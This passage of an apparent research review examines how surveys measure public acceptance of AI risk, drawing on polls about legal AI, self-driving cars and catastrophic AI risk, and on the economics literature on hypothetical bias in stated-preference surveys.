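Research on legal AI is further from producing a rate of acceptable risk. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) gave 488 Germans a story about a landlord and a tenant who each consult an AI about their dispute and then have another AI mediate it without a human judge. Respondents' average agreement that the benefits outweigh the risks was 3.29 out of 5 for consultation and 3.28 for mediation, even though only mediation falls into the high-risk category of the EU's AI Act. These ratings are mildly favourable, but they cannot show how much risk people would accept because the question specified no error rate or saving.

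The respondents' written explanations are more useful because they include conditions that researchers could turn into attributes for a choice experiment. Some respondents would accept legal AI if a lawyer checked its output or a judge still made the final decision, and some would allow it only in simple disputes.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have provided the longest test of using surveys to decide how much risk is acceptable, because researchers were surveying people about them before anyone could ride in one without a driver. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) presented 499 people with different accident frequencies and asked whether they would accept the risk. For equal shares of people to accept self-driving and human-driven cars, the self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe, with 75% to 80% fewer accidents. But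 for half of the respondents to find the risk from self-driving cars broadly acceptable, it had to be about a hundredth of the existing traffic risk. A regulator could therefore take two standards from the same survey, one at least twenty times stricter than the other.

People may demand extra safety from self-driving cars partly because they overrate their own driving. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, ran three studies with 4,566 people and found that many consider themselves better than the average driver. To them, a self-driving car that is safer than the average driver can still seem less safe than driving themselves. Their survey answers then reflect a mistaken belief about their own risk as well as a preference for safety.

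People can want different things as citizens and as buyers. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan reported six online surveys of 1,928 Americans. In one, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Yet for themselves, people preferred a car that would protect its passengers, and they were only about a third as likely to consider buying a self-driving car if the government required it to minimise total deaths. The researchers warned that such a rule could lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology. The difference between these answers shows that "what the public prefers" depends on whether the question is about a rule for everyone or a purchase. Nobody could buy either car, so the surveys do not show which preference people would have acted on.

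The largest survey of this kind was the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Awad and colleagues (2018) analysed nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories in *The Moral Machine experiment*. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The results were not representative, despite the size of the sample, because visitors chose to take part and many were young, educated men.

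Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that the Moral Machine website forced people to choose which group would die, so nobody could say that the car should ignore age, sex or status. When Bigman and Gray added an option to treat people equally, most respondents chose it. The original answers may still show which way people lean when they have to choose, but they don't show that people want manufacturers to build those preferences into cars. A larger sample would not have helped, because no respondent could choose equal treatment.

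More recent work has tried to turn such choices into a formula that a car could use. For *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (2025), Gros, Kester and colleagues gave 89 Dutch university students 24 crash scenarios, each with two possible actions and a status quo option. The options differed in six respects, including physical harm, legality and whether the victim had already had the chance of a full life. The fitted model correctly predicted 63.8% of choices in data held back for testing. They present this as a proof of concept. The formula is far from representing a society's preferences, since the study surveyed only 89 students and the model mispredicted more than a third of the test choices.

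Lawmakers have not simply adopted the survey answers. In 2017, before the Moral Machine results appeared, an ethics commission appointed by the German government rejected distinguishing between potential victims by personal features such as age or sex. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving also forbids weighing lives by personal characteristics, although Moral Machine respondents strongly preferred to spare the young. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is stricter than matching the average driver, but the Act sets no fourfold or hundredfold safety margin.

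The researchers themselves have had some influence. Bonnefon chaired a European Commission expert group whose 2020 report recommended handling crash dilemmas through principles for distributing risk fairly among road users. Distributing risk is closer to the decisions engineers face, such as how much room a car should leave a cyclist, than choosing between two certain deaths is.

### Familiar harms and later behaviour

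Most people know what it is like to wait for a decision, pay a medical bill or travel by car, and many of the probabilities in these surveys are moderate. Respondents can picture ten missed children in every 100, or a rise in wrongful rejections from 30% to 33%. Even so, claimants and non-claimants disagreed about a system that only one group had to use, and vague descriptions of accuracy produced results that are hard to believe. People asked about an AI catastrophe have no comparable experience, and the chance of one may be well below 1%.

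Researchers could also compare survey answers about particular uses of AI with later behaviour. A hospital could record how many patients decline an AI-planned treatment, and a welfare office could let claimants choose between a fast automated decision and a slower human one. In several cities, passengers can already choose whether to ride in a driverless taxi. Their choices would be a good check on what people said they would ride in, but a poor one on what they would accept as pedestrians, who cannot choose which cars drive past them. Behaviour would be a similarly poor check on answers about a catastrophe that affects everyone, because nearly everyone would be exposed to the risk without choosing it.

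## What surveys on catastrophic AI risk and the pace of development have found

Polls on AI and catastrophe are now common, but only one public survey appears to have given numbers for both the risk and what people would give up to lower it. That survey, Australia's Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence 2025, offered the choice between a 5% risk now and a 0.5% risk in ten years. Other surveys describe what people would give up in words such as "slower", or leave it out.

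### The Australian survey

Besides the 80% support for the ten-year delay, Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, reports three other results on how much risk people would accept:

- 94% expect AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
- A majority would support even a fifty-year delay.
- Half would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

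Noetel's article doesn't give the wording of the questions, explain how the team recruited respondents or name a funder. It refers readers to a technical report, which the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates to 26 November 2025, but the report does not appear in web searches. The wording matters for all four results. Respondents may have read a definition of catastrophe or supplied their own. They may have seen the actual risk of a flight, or only the words "commercial aviation". If the same people answered about ten years and then about fifty, some may have repeated their first answer to be consistent.

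The 5% starting risk is defensible. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Before the event, held at Harvard University, the audience gave a median of between 40% and 60% on a similar question. The audience chose to attend, so they don't represent the public, but some Australians may be just as pessimistic. Anyone who puts the risk at 50% has to set that belief aside to answer a question that assumes it is 5%.

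### Aviation-grade safety and a 1% risk

The answers about aviation and about the 1% risk are hard to reconcile. If the same people answered both questions, and everyone who did not refuse the 1% risk accepted it, then half of the sample accepted the risk. Only 6% did not ask for AI to be as safe as flying, so at least 44% of respondents asked for that level of safety and also accepted a 1% chance of catastrophe. The overlap would be smaller if some people were unsure about the 1% risk.

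These two standards differ greatly. Noetel puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight. Someone who takes four flights a year for 75 years therefore runs a total risk of about 1 in 100,000. A 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone is 1,000 times as high. If the catastrophe killed one person in ten, the individual's risk would still be 100 times as high.

People could give both answers without being confused. As Noetel reports it, the aviation question attaches no downside to safety, whereas the other question offers an enormous reward for accepting risk. A person can want AI to be as safe as flying and still gamble for 20 more years of life. The two questions may also have made people think of different systems, such as a chatbot or a medical program in one case and a far more powerful future system in the other. On any of these readings, the 94% figure reflects a hope for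 safe technology. It doesn't show the highest risk people would accept, because nobody had to give anything up.

The 1% question comes much closer to measuring a maximum acceptable risk. If half of the sample refused 1%, the median limit for this reward is about 1%. That is low for people who care mainly about their own survival. Someone with 40 years left, who counted only expected years of life, would accept up to a one in three chance of immediate death to gain another 20 years (⅔ × 60 = 40). Those who refused 1% must have considered something else, perhaps their children and later generations, or doubts about whether AI would deliver the reward. Such doubts are plausible, since only 23% of the sample trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

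Others may reject the trade-off on principle. In a survey of Americans by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% disagreed with a similar view, that creating AI would be wrong regardless of the potential benefits. The rest include people who neither agreed nor disagreed.

Noetel's headline claim that the safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than people think requires more care. The article compares the 1-in-30-million risk of a single flight with forecasters' estimates of a 2% to 12% risk of AI catastrophe by 2100, even though the second risk covers about 75 years. Dividing 2% by 1 in 30 million gives 600,000, so the figure of 4,000 must come from another calculation.

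The 4,000 figure appears to compare deaths per year. Noetel likens the AI risk to five Dreamliners crashing every day. At about 330 people per plane, that is roughly 600,000 deaths a year, or 4,000 times aviation's 150. Over 75 years, it comes to 45 million expected deaths. For a 2% chance of catastrophe to produce that many, the catastrophe would have to kill more than two billion people, an assumption the article does not state. The figure also combines respondents' hope for aviation-grade safety with forecasters' estimates of the danger, so it doesn't measure what the public would give up.

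### Ten years or fifty

A majority still supported the delay when it was fifty years instead of ten, although at most trade-off rates support would have collapsed. In the worked example, where people would wait five years for each percentage point cut from the risk, 73% choose the ten-year delay but only 10% would choose a fifty-year delay for the same cut.

Noetel doesn't give the exact level of support for a fifty-year delay, and the trade-off rate depends heavily on it. The table applies the logit formula to 80% support for a ten-year delay and three possible levels of support for a fifty-year delay, assuming that both delays reduce risk equally.

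| Support for a fifty-year delay | Implied trade-off rate |
|---|---|
| 51% | 11 years per percentage point |
| 60% | 15 years per percentage point |
| 70% | 25 years per percentage point |

All three rates imply extraordinary patience. But the formula assumes that people dislike waiting, and many Australians may not. In the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), almost two-thirds of respondents said that AI was moving too fast, and 46% said its risks outweighed its benefits. The campaign wants stronger safeguards, so it has an interest in the result, but American polls by news organisations show similar concern about the pace. Someone who would rather not have advanced AI at all sees delay as a benefit in itself and would choose it even if the risk stayed at 5%, so the bound of 2.2 years per percentage point does not apply to them.

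A longer delay could also matter less to older people. An 85-year-old may not expect to see advanced AI whether it arrives in ten years or fifty, while a 30-year-old would be 40 in one case and 80 in the other. If patience explained the result, support for the longer delay should fall most among the young.

Answers to the 1% question suggest another explanation. Half of the sample refused that risk despite the reward, and these people would presumably choose the lower risk however long the delay. A majority for waiting fifty years would then need only a few more votes. If 55% of the whole sample supported the fifty-year delay, support among the other half would have fallen from 60% for ten years to 10% for fifty. Those respondents would be reacting strongly to the length of the wait, but the overall figure would not show this.

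People may also have taken in the idea of waiting for safety but paid little attention to the number of years, which would be a form of scope neglect. The published results cannot rule this out, because they don't show whether support would fall if the wait reduced the risk by less.

Support for such a long delay also may not reflect strong feeling about catastrophe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising people in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the most effective. Being moved by a message differs from choosing between two futures, but the result gives some reason to doubt that the 80% would do much to bring about the delay.

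### Polls that describe the cost in words

Several American polls address similar questions but don't use quantities. Vigers and Lall describe a Gallup poll in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, and The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* covers the 2025 Axios Harris 100 Poll. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between policies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026), YouGov (2026), and Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) all cover whether Americans want AI development to slow down.

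| Source | Who ran or sponsored the poll | Cost that respondents saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project | Slower development of AI | 80% for keeping safety rules, 9% for speed, 11% unsure |
| The Daily Beast | Axios and Harris | Slower progress | 77% for getting AI right, 23% for speed |
| AI Policy Institute | The institute itself | Objections in words, such as slower innovation | 78% for mandatory standards, 8% for no regulation, 14% unsure |
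| CBS News | CBS News | No amount reported | Slow development down but do not stop it |
| YouGov | The Economist and YouGov | None | 71% too fast, 2% too slow (May 2026) |
| Ortutay and Sanders | Associated Press and NORC | None | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow (October 2026) |

Gallup asked people whether they preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security "even if" AI developed more slowly, or to have the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. Because each option comes with a drawback, this is better than asking whether safety matters, but "more slowly" could mean a delay of a month or a decade. The question also combines AI safety with data security, so a person worried only about leaked medical records would give the same answer as one worried about extinction.

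Many respondents would not see slower development as a sacrifice. If the 64% who told the Associated Press that AI is moving too fast had all favoured rules in Gallup's poll, only 16 points of Gallup's 80% would come from people who were content with the pace, or wanted it faster, but were willing to slow down for safety. That is a lower limit on the share making a real sacrifice, and only a rough one, since the two polls sampled different people at different times.

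In the Gallup survey, 79% of Americans also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% wanted both this lead and the rules. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, works on American technological competitiveness, which may be why the survey covered both subjects. But Gallup did not ask people to choose between them. A respondent who expects China to slow down too may support rules that they would oppose if China raced ahead.

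The AI Policy Institute's survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 comes closer to a real decision because respondents had to choose between policies. They preferred mandatory standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. When the only alternative to a ban was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. The institute described this ban as temporary, lasting until research proves the systems safe.

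Voters seem to have ranked the three policies fairly consistently. Under the logit formula, the odds of choosing standards over the ban (66 to 21, or 3.1) multiplied by the odds of choosing the ban over no regulation (63 to 17, or 3.7) should equal the odds of choosing standards over no regulation. The product is about 11.6, and the actual odds were 9.8 (78 to 8). But the ranking cannot show how much delay or lost income voters would accept to get the standards, because the survey described the costs only in words.

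The same survey shows how much support for a restriction depends on the alternative. A ban on a local data centre was chosen by 57% of respondents when the alternative had no AI rules, but by only 38% when it came with guardrails. Similarly, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it, but few chose a ban on systems more powerful than today's when mandatory standards were also an option. The two questions set different thresholds, which may explain part of the gap.

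Some of the 80% in Australia who supported the ten-year delay might likewise have preferred mandatory testing if the survey had also offered it. The CBS News finding that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it also suggests this.

The institute wrote its own questions and recruited voters from online panels that people choose to join. It reports that YouGov got similar results in 2023 when it repeated some of the institute's earlier questions word for word. That is reassuring about the panels, but repeating the same questions doesn't test whether their wording was neutral. In 2026, support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight ways of asking about it.

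Public alarm about extinction rose sharply between the last two polls in the table. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in early September, after millions of people learned that leading AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction. A week later, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Yet the share saying that AI was moving too fast was 71% in May and 64% in October. The pollsters and questions differed, so the lower figure doesn't prove that concern about the pace fell, but the polls show no sign of a large rise. Many people newly worried about extinction may already have wanted AI to slow down for other reasons, such as jobs.

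### Conjoint experiments across countries

The widest international evidence comes from a conjoint experiment that the political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg ran in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Participants each compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". None mentioned a catastrophe or gave any quantities.

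The 12-point advantage for safety understates people's preference for safety when the two aims competed directly. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. Removing those pairs implies that about 60% chose safety and 40% innovation when one proposal favoured each. This is a clear majority, but much smaller than Gallup's 80% to 9%. The surveys covered different countries and set different tasks. Conjoint respondents had to weigh the aim against two other features and could not say they were unsure.

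Respondents also tended to pick the first proposal they saw, choosing it 55.8% of the time, nearly 12 points more often than the second. This doesn't distort the average preference for safety, because each aim appeared equally often in both positions, but it does suggest that many people chose without much thought. About 39% failed a demanding attention check, and the preference for safety was slightly stronger among those who passed.

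In China, the advantage for safety was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). If Chinese respondents had no preference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. The result for India also narrowly missed significance when the researchers weighted the sample to match the population. Only about 5% of the Indian sample had a low level of education, so some of those respondents counted as many as 17 times. Without weights, the preference for safety was significant in both countries. The data are too uncertain to show that the Chinese or Indian public is indifferent, though support for safety looks weaker there than in Britain, Germany or the United States.

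People can prefer safety without opposing innovation. On average, respondents rated even the less popular types of proposal above the midpoint of a seven-point scale. Respondents with high incomes, higher education and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than others. Most people who build and regulate AI belong to this group, so their preferences may be a poor guide to the public's.

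*Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (Ehret, 2022) came closer to measuring a trade-off by giving each AI system both harms and benefits. With support from a research centre at Nuffield College, Oxford, Ehret asked 932 people in five countries in 2019 which of two algorithms the law should prohibit. Seven features of the algorithms varied, including the risk of unemployment, the creation of new jobs and the use of personal data. The table shows how many percentage points some of these features added to or subtracted from the chance that people would prohibit an algorithm.

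| Feature | Germany | Britain | Chile | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of unemployment | +15 | +11 | +11 | +7 | +7 |
| New jobs | −13 | −14 | −9 | −13 | −7 |
| Data collection without consent | +22 | +14 | −3* | +9 | +8 |
| Discrimination | +17 | +10 | +9 | +4* | +2* |

\* Not statistically significant. The Indian figure for unemployment is for a "somewhat high" risk.

In Germany, new jobs did not make up for data collection without consent, since the harm added 22 points and the benefit removed only 13. In China, the same benefit slightly outweighed the same harm. These comparisons indicate what people would give up, but not how much. For example, people shown the highest level of unemployment risk read that they and others like them faced a significant risk of losing their jobs, but were given no probability.

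People also had to prohibit one algorithm in every pair, even if they would have allowed both, so the experiment can show which systems people most wanted to ban but not whether they wanted to ban any. Ehret also asked people to rate their approval of each algorithm, without a forced choice, and found a similar pattern. The sample averaged fewer than 190 people per country, so many of the national differences are uncertain.

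Some harms appeared to outweigh every economic benefit offered. Ehret used the results to predict how people would respond to an algorithm that discriminated, took data without consent, chose between people and money, and worked in a way nobody could understand. Germans were more likely than average to prohibit it even if it created jobs and put nobody out of work.

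## Do people choose in surveys as they would choose in fact?

Economists have measured hypothetical bias, the gap between stated and real choices, in hundreds of comparisons. But nearly all of those comparisons involve things that researchers could sell, collect donations for or watch people choose.

### How researchers measure the gap

In 1979, Bishop and Heberlein made one of the first comparisons of hypothetical and actual choices. They asked hunters about selling their goose-hunting permits and also made real cash offers. According to Johnston and colleagues, the hypothetical answers overstated the price at which hunters would sell by about 60%. Most later work reports this bias as the ratio of stated to actual value, which is about 1.6 here and would be 1 if there were no bias.

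The measured gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay depends partly on whether the same people do both. People who state an amount first may stick to it when they have to pay, in order to look consistent. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that the gap is larger when one group states an amount and a separate group pays.

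In a choice experiment, researchers can give answers real consequences by drawing one task at random and carrying out what the person chose. Other studies compare survey answers with real choices, such as the drugs doctors prescribe or the routes drivers take. These benchmarks also have flaws. In laboratory studies of environmental goods, for example, participants usually spend money the researchers have just given them.

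### Typical ratios

The best-known estimate comes from List and Gallet (2001), who found across 29 studies that stated values were about three times actual values (as summarised in Stefani, Scarpa and Lombardi, 2014). Later reviews have mostly found smaller gaps. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) included only willingness-to-pay studies that obtained the stated and actual values by the same method. *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) used a larger set and separated surveys that tried to correct the bias from those that did not.

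| Review | Comparisons | Mean ratio | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues (28 studies) | 83 | 2.60 | 1.35 |
| Atozou and colleagues (87 studies) | 462 | 2.11 | 1.41 |
| – surveys with a remedy | 171 | 1.42 | 1.08 |
| – surveys without one | 291 | 2.52 | 1.58 |

The means are much higher than the medians because a ratio can rise without limit but cannot fall below zero. In the data of Murphy and colleagues, the ratio ranged from 0.76 to 25.08, and the highest value alone added nearly 0.3 to the mean. In half of the comparisons, people overstated their willingness to pay by 35% or less, or did not overstate it. The median therefore describes an ordinary survey better than the mean does, because a few surveys with very large overstatements raise the mean. Someone with a new survey and no real payments to compare it with cannot tell whether its overstatement is ordinary or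 very large.

The estimated gap between stated and actual values also depends on how reviewers combine the studies. Kanya and colleagues (2019) found that stated values were 3.2 times actual ones on a simple average, but 1.79 times in a formal meta-analysis. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, by Schmidt and Bijmolt, covers 77 studies, and Haghani and colleagues give its ratio of stated to actual values as about 1.2.

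None of these figures transfers easily to AI, because the sums were small. Half of the stated values in Murphy and colleagues' data were below $7.18, and the highest was $301. The gap between stated and actual values also grew with the amount. Their basic equation predicts a ratio of stated to actual value of 1.84 for a stated value of $7.18 and 2.59 for one of $26.55. Murphy and colleagues also say that a $10 answer would be almost free of bias, but the same equation gives a ratio of about 2. Some of this growth is arithmetic, because overstating a value makes the stated amount larger. Even so, a tax of $200 a year for AI testing would be near the top of the range, and the studies measured nothing like a ten-year wait.

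Reviewers also disagree about whether the gap is wider for public goods, such as clean air, than for private ones. The largest review, Penn and Hu's *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (2018), covered 131 studies and, according to Atozou and colleagues, found a wider gap for public goods. Another review found a wider gap for private goods. In Atozou and colleagues' data, the medians are almost the same, at 1.39 for public goods and 1.41 for private ones.

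### Trade-off rates and total support

Choice experiments may measure trade-off rates better than they measure total demand. Haghani and colleagues reviewed 57 tests and found that many showed bias in how often people bought or donated, but not in how they traded one feature against another. In an experiment with beef steaks, people overstated how likely they were to buy a steak, but not how much more they would pay for one steak than another. In a study of donations to restore land after wildfires, three times as many people agreed to give when the payment was hypothetical as when it was real.

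The same could happen with risk packages. In the worked example, 73% choose the ten-year delay. Suppose people enjoy choosing the responsible-looking option in a survey, which adds 0.5 to that option's utility. The share choosing the delay would rise to 82%, but a researcher who estimates this bonus separately would still find a rate of five years per point. So the 80% support in Australia could be too high even if a well-designed choice experiment would get the rate right.

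Evidence on moral goods makes this less reassuring. Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter (2012) compared hypothetical and real choices about contributions to a wildlife campaign and about a voucher that people could keep. They found significant bias in the trade-off rates for the campaign but none for the voucher. Their explanation is that people enjoy seeing themselves as good, and a survey lets them do so without spending anything. Protecting everyone from a catastrophe is also a moral good, so surveys about it may be biased in the same way. If a survey inflated the weight people put on risk by half, from 0.40 to 0.60, the estimated rate would rise from 5 to 7.5 years per point.

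People may also mind waiting more when they actually have to wait. In a laboratory experiment by Krčál and colleagues (2019), people valued unexpected waiting time only 70% as highly in hypothetical choices as in real ones. Studies of drivers in the United States and Denmark also found that people understated the value of their time. A wait in a laboratory is a poor guide to a ten-year wait for new technology. But if respondents understated their dislike of delay as much as in the experiment, and also overstated the weight they put on risk by half, a true rate of five years would appear as nearly eleven.

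The results also vary by field. Of 18 tests with consumer goods, 11 found strong evidence of bias, as did 12 of 14 in transport. In health, seven of ten found little or none, but this may not carry over to questions about AI risk. All ten health studies compared the same people's stated and actual choices, so a wish to be consistent may have narrowed the gap. Most patients also know more about their own treatment than anyone knows about an AI catastrophe.

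Real choices are also usually less random than survey answers. Stefani and colleagues found that actual values were about two-thirds as spread out as stated ones, partly because they were smaller. If real votes on AI were less random too, a survey could measure everyone's trade-off rate correctly and still mispredict the size of the majority.

### The dispute after the Exxon Valdez

The argument about hypothetical bias became heated when companies faced large bills based on surveys. In 1989, the year of the Exxon Valdez spill, a US appeals court ruled that compensation for environmental damage could include the value people attach to a place's existence, which only stated preference surveys can measure.

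After the spill, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) set up an expert panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. The panel concluded in 1993 that a careful survey could give courts a starting point for assessing damages. It recommended asking people to vote in an advisory referendum on a programme with a stated cost, instead of asking them to name a sum. Murphy and colleagues note in an earlier version of their paper that NOAA's recommendations suggest halving the stated values.

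The economist Jerry Hausman, who had edited the volume of research by Exxon's consultants, criticized these surveys again in 2012 in an article subtitled *From Dubious to Hopeless*. He argued that three problems remained after two decades of research: hypothetical bias, the large gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept, and answers that barely change with the size of the good. He concluded that no number was still better than one from such a survey.

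Richard Carson, who had worked on the Exxon Valdez survey, defended the method in the same journal. He pointed out that governments put an implicit value on effects they do not measure, which is zero when they ignore an effect and infinite when they forbid it at any cost. Haab and colleagues (2013) added that Hausman had reviewed the evidence selectively. They thought the anomalies were a reason to do more research rather than give up the method, though they did not consider the dispute settled in its favour.

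Carson's point also applies to AI. A government that ignores the public's willingness to wait for safer AI is still making a trade-off on the public's behalf. But this supports using a survey only if its answers are better than the judgement officials would otherwise rely on. A survey that overstated people's patience threefold could lead to a worse decision than no survey.

After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill in the Gulf of Mexico, a team led by Richard Bishop used the method to estimate what American households would pay to prevent similar damage. The team reported in *Science* in 2017 that the answers were consistent with economic theory. For example, support fell as the tax rose. Passing such tests makes a survey more credible but cannot rule out hypothetical bias, because support would still fall as the tax rose if everyone voted as though each dollar of tax were only fifty cents.

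### When an honest answer is the best answer

Carson and Groves (2007) changed the terms of the dispute by asking when a respondent would have a reason to tell the truth. Economists call a question incentive compatible if answering truthfully is the respondent's best strategy. The argument for a referendum question depends on four premises:

1. The respondent cares whether the programme goes ahead and what it costs.
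2. The respondent believes that a yes vote makes the programme more likely, even if only slightly.
3. The respondent expects to have to pay the stated cost if the programme goes ahead, and cannot avoid paying.
4. The survey asks for a single yes-or-no vote, and the answer affects nothing else.

Suppose a law on AI testing would cost each household $200 a year, and one respondent considers it worth $150. If a yes vote raises the law's chance of passing by one in a million, it gives that respondent an expected loss of $50 ÷ 1,000,000, or $0.00005. The loss is tiny, but it still makes "no" the better answer. For someone who considers the law worth $250, a yes vote brings an expected gain of the same size, so "yes" is better. Both respondents therefore do best by answering honestly, however small their chance of influencing the result.

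The argument fails if either belief is missing. If respondents think the survey won't change anything, they lose nothing by answering carelessly, so the theory can't predict their answers. If they expect others to pay, voting yes gives them a chance of $150 in benefits at no cost, and the survey counts them as supporters even if they would reject the law at its real price. Survey questions about voluntary donations have a similar flaw, because people can say yes to encourage a charity to set up a fund and then give nothing.

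Choice experiments usually break the fourth premise because they ask several questions and often offer three options. A person whose favourite is a twenty-year delay may choose a ten-year one because it seems more likely to win. A single vote avoids this, but Lewis, Richardson and Schuhmann (2025) warn that it yields little information and can make estimates imprecise. Researchers therefore have to choose between giving people a reason to answer honestly and asking enough questions to identify a trade-off rate.

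A more basic objection is that the incentive is too weak to matter. The pleasure of supporting a good cause could easily outweigh a loss of $0.00005. But voters in a large election face equally weak incentives, and most people still treat an election as a real choice. The theory therefore supports comparing a survey to a vote, but it is less useful for predicting whether people would spend their own money in a shop.

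Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012) tested the theory in a field experiment on a public good. Haghani and colleagues report the result that hypothetical choices can reveal people's true preferences if they believe their answers have more than a weak chance of influencing policy. According to Little and colleagues (2012), some economists have concluded that researchers should ask how consequential respondents believe their answers are, rather than simply sort surveys into "hypothetical" and "actual". But researchers can't assign that belief directly. People who trust a government to listen may differ in other ways from those who don't, so comparing the two groups doesn't show that convincing sceptics their answers matter would make those answers accurate.

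### Could anyone believe this about AI?

The second premise is very hard to meet for the choice between a 5% risk now and a 0.5% risk in ten years. Australia cannot delay advanced AI for the whole world, and respondents probably know that. They would have to believe that their answers might influence the Australian government, that the government might then influence the United States and China, and that the resulting delay would lower the risk.

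The third premise is no easier to meet. A delay would be compulsory for everyone, but the many Australians who think AI is already moving too fast may not expect to lose anything by it. Unless people expect to miss something they want, such as a treatment for an illness in the family, voting for a delay is like voting for a programme that someone else will pay for.

Both beliefs are more plausible for smaller decisions. A government could truthfully say that it would consider the results before deciding how much to spend on a national testing scheme, and it could raise the money through taxes. A developer deciding whether to pause for six weeks could also promise to consider the results, though respondents might still expect to lose nothing themselves. Such surveys would measure support for particular policies. To infer what people would give up for a lower chance of catastrophe, researchers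 would also need to know how much respondents thought each policy would lower it.

### Comparisons with real votes

Real votes are the closest benchmark for decisions that affect everyone. Some Swiss municipalities used to decide citizenship applications by local referendum, after sending voters a short description of each applicant. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) compared these votes with conjoint experiments in which Swiss respondents judged hypothetical applicants. The characteristics that helped or hurt applicants in the referendums had similar effects in the survey, and the match was closest when respondents compared two applicants side by side. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) cites the study as evidence that carefully designed surveys can predict actual choices.

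This is encouraging for conjoint studies such as Lundgren and Tallberg's, because the Swiss respondents had no more at stake than theirs did. The Swiss survey also covered a subject on which people might have hidden their prejudices. But the comparison tested how much each characteristic changed support, which is closer to a trade-off rate than to a forecast of how many people would vote yes. Swiss voters had also decided such cases before and could picture the applicants, whereas no electorate has voted on a stated chance of catastrophe.

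### Repeating the survey

In test-retest studies, researchers ask the same people the same questions again weeks or months later to see whether their answers change. This doesn't require a real choice for comparison, so researchers could do it for surveys about AI catastrophe. Johnston and colleagues consider reliability well supported, but such a test would not detect a bias that people repeat each time.

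Luchini and Watson (2014) told participants how much money each option was worth, so the researchers knew which choice was correct. Participants still failed to choose the most valuable options consistently, even when they were paid according to their choices. Some mistakes that look like hypothetical bias may therefore come from the difficulty of the task.

Preferences can also change after an accurate survey. Araña and León (2013) used a choice experiment to predict market shares for products that differed in social responsibility. The predictions were very accurate at first but less so as the market developed. Similarly, a 2025 survey about AI could have measured preferences correctly and still be out of date after the public alarm about extinction in September 2026. To tell a change of mind from random answering, researchers would need to question the same people several times and record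 what they had learned in between.

### Remedies and their effects

The most common remedy, known as cheap talk, is to remind respondents of the bias before they choose. In a script, researchers explain that people tend to overstate what they would pay and ask respondents to answer as if the choice were real. In one American survey on meat patties, respondents were told that 80% of people in an earlier study had said they would buy a product, but only 43% bought it when it reached the shops.

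The evidence for reminders is mixed. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga (2025), in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, examined 12 tests with published scripts. Three found the reminder effective, four had mixed results and five found no effect. As the review describes them, none of the first three included a group that made real choices, so they showed only that people stated lower values after the reminder. Telling people they exaggerate could lower their answers even if they were not exaggerating.

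A test without real choices is also hard to interpret when the reminder has no effect, because there may have been no bias to remove. In *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, Penn and Hu (2019) found that reminders worked better when the actual bias was larger, when the survey concerned public goods, and when they were combined with other remedies.

Certainty follow-ups are questions about how sure people are of each answer. In a study by Champ and colleagues (1997), hypothetical donations far exceeded real ones, but the difference disappeared when the researchers counted only yes answers from people who were very certain. Later results have been less consistent. According to the second part of the review by Haghani and colleagues, one study of flood protection found that adjusting for uncertainty raised willingness to pay, and another found that the wrong adjustment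 could make bias worse.

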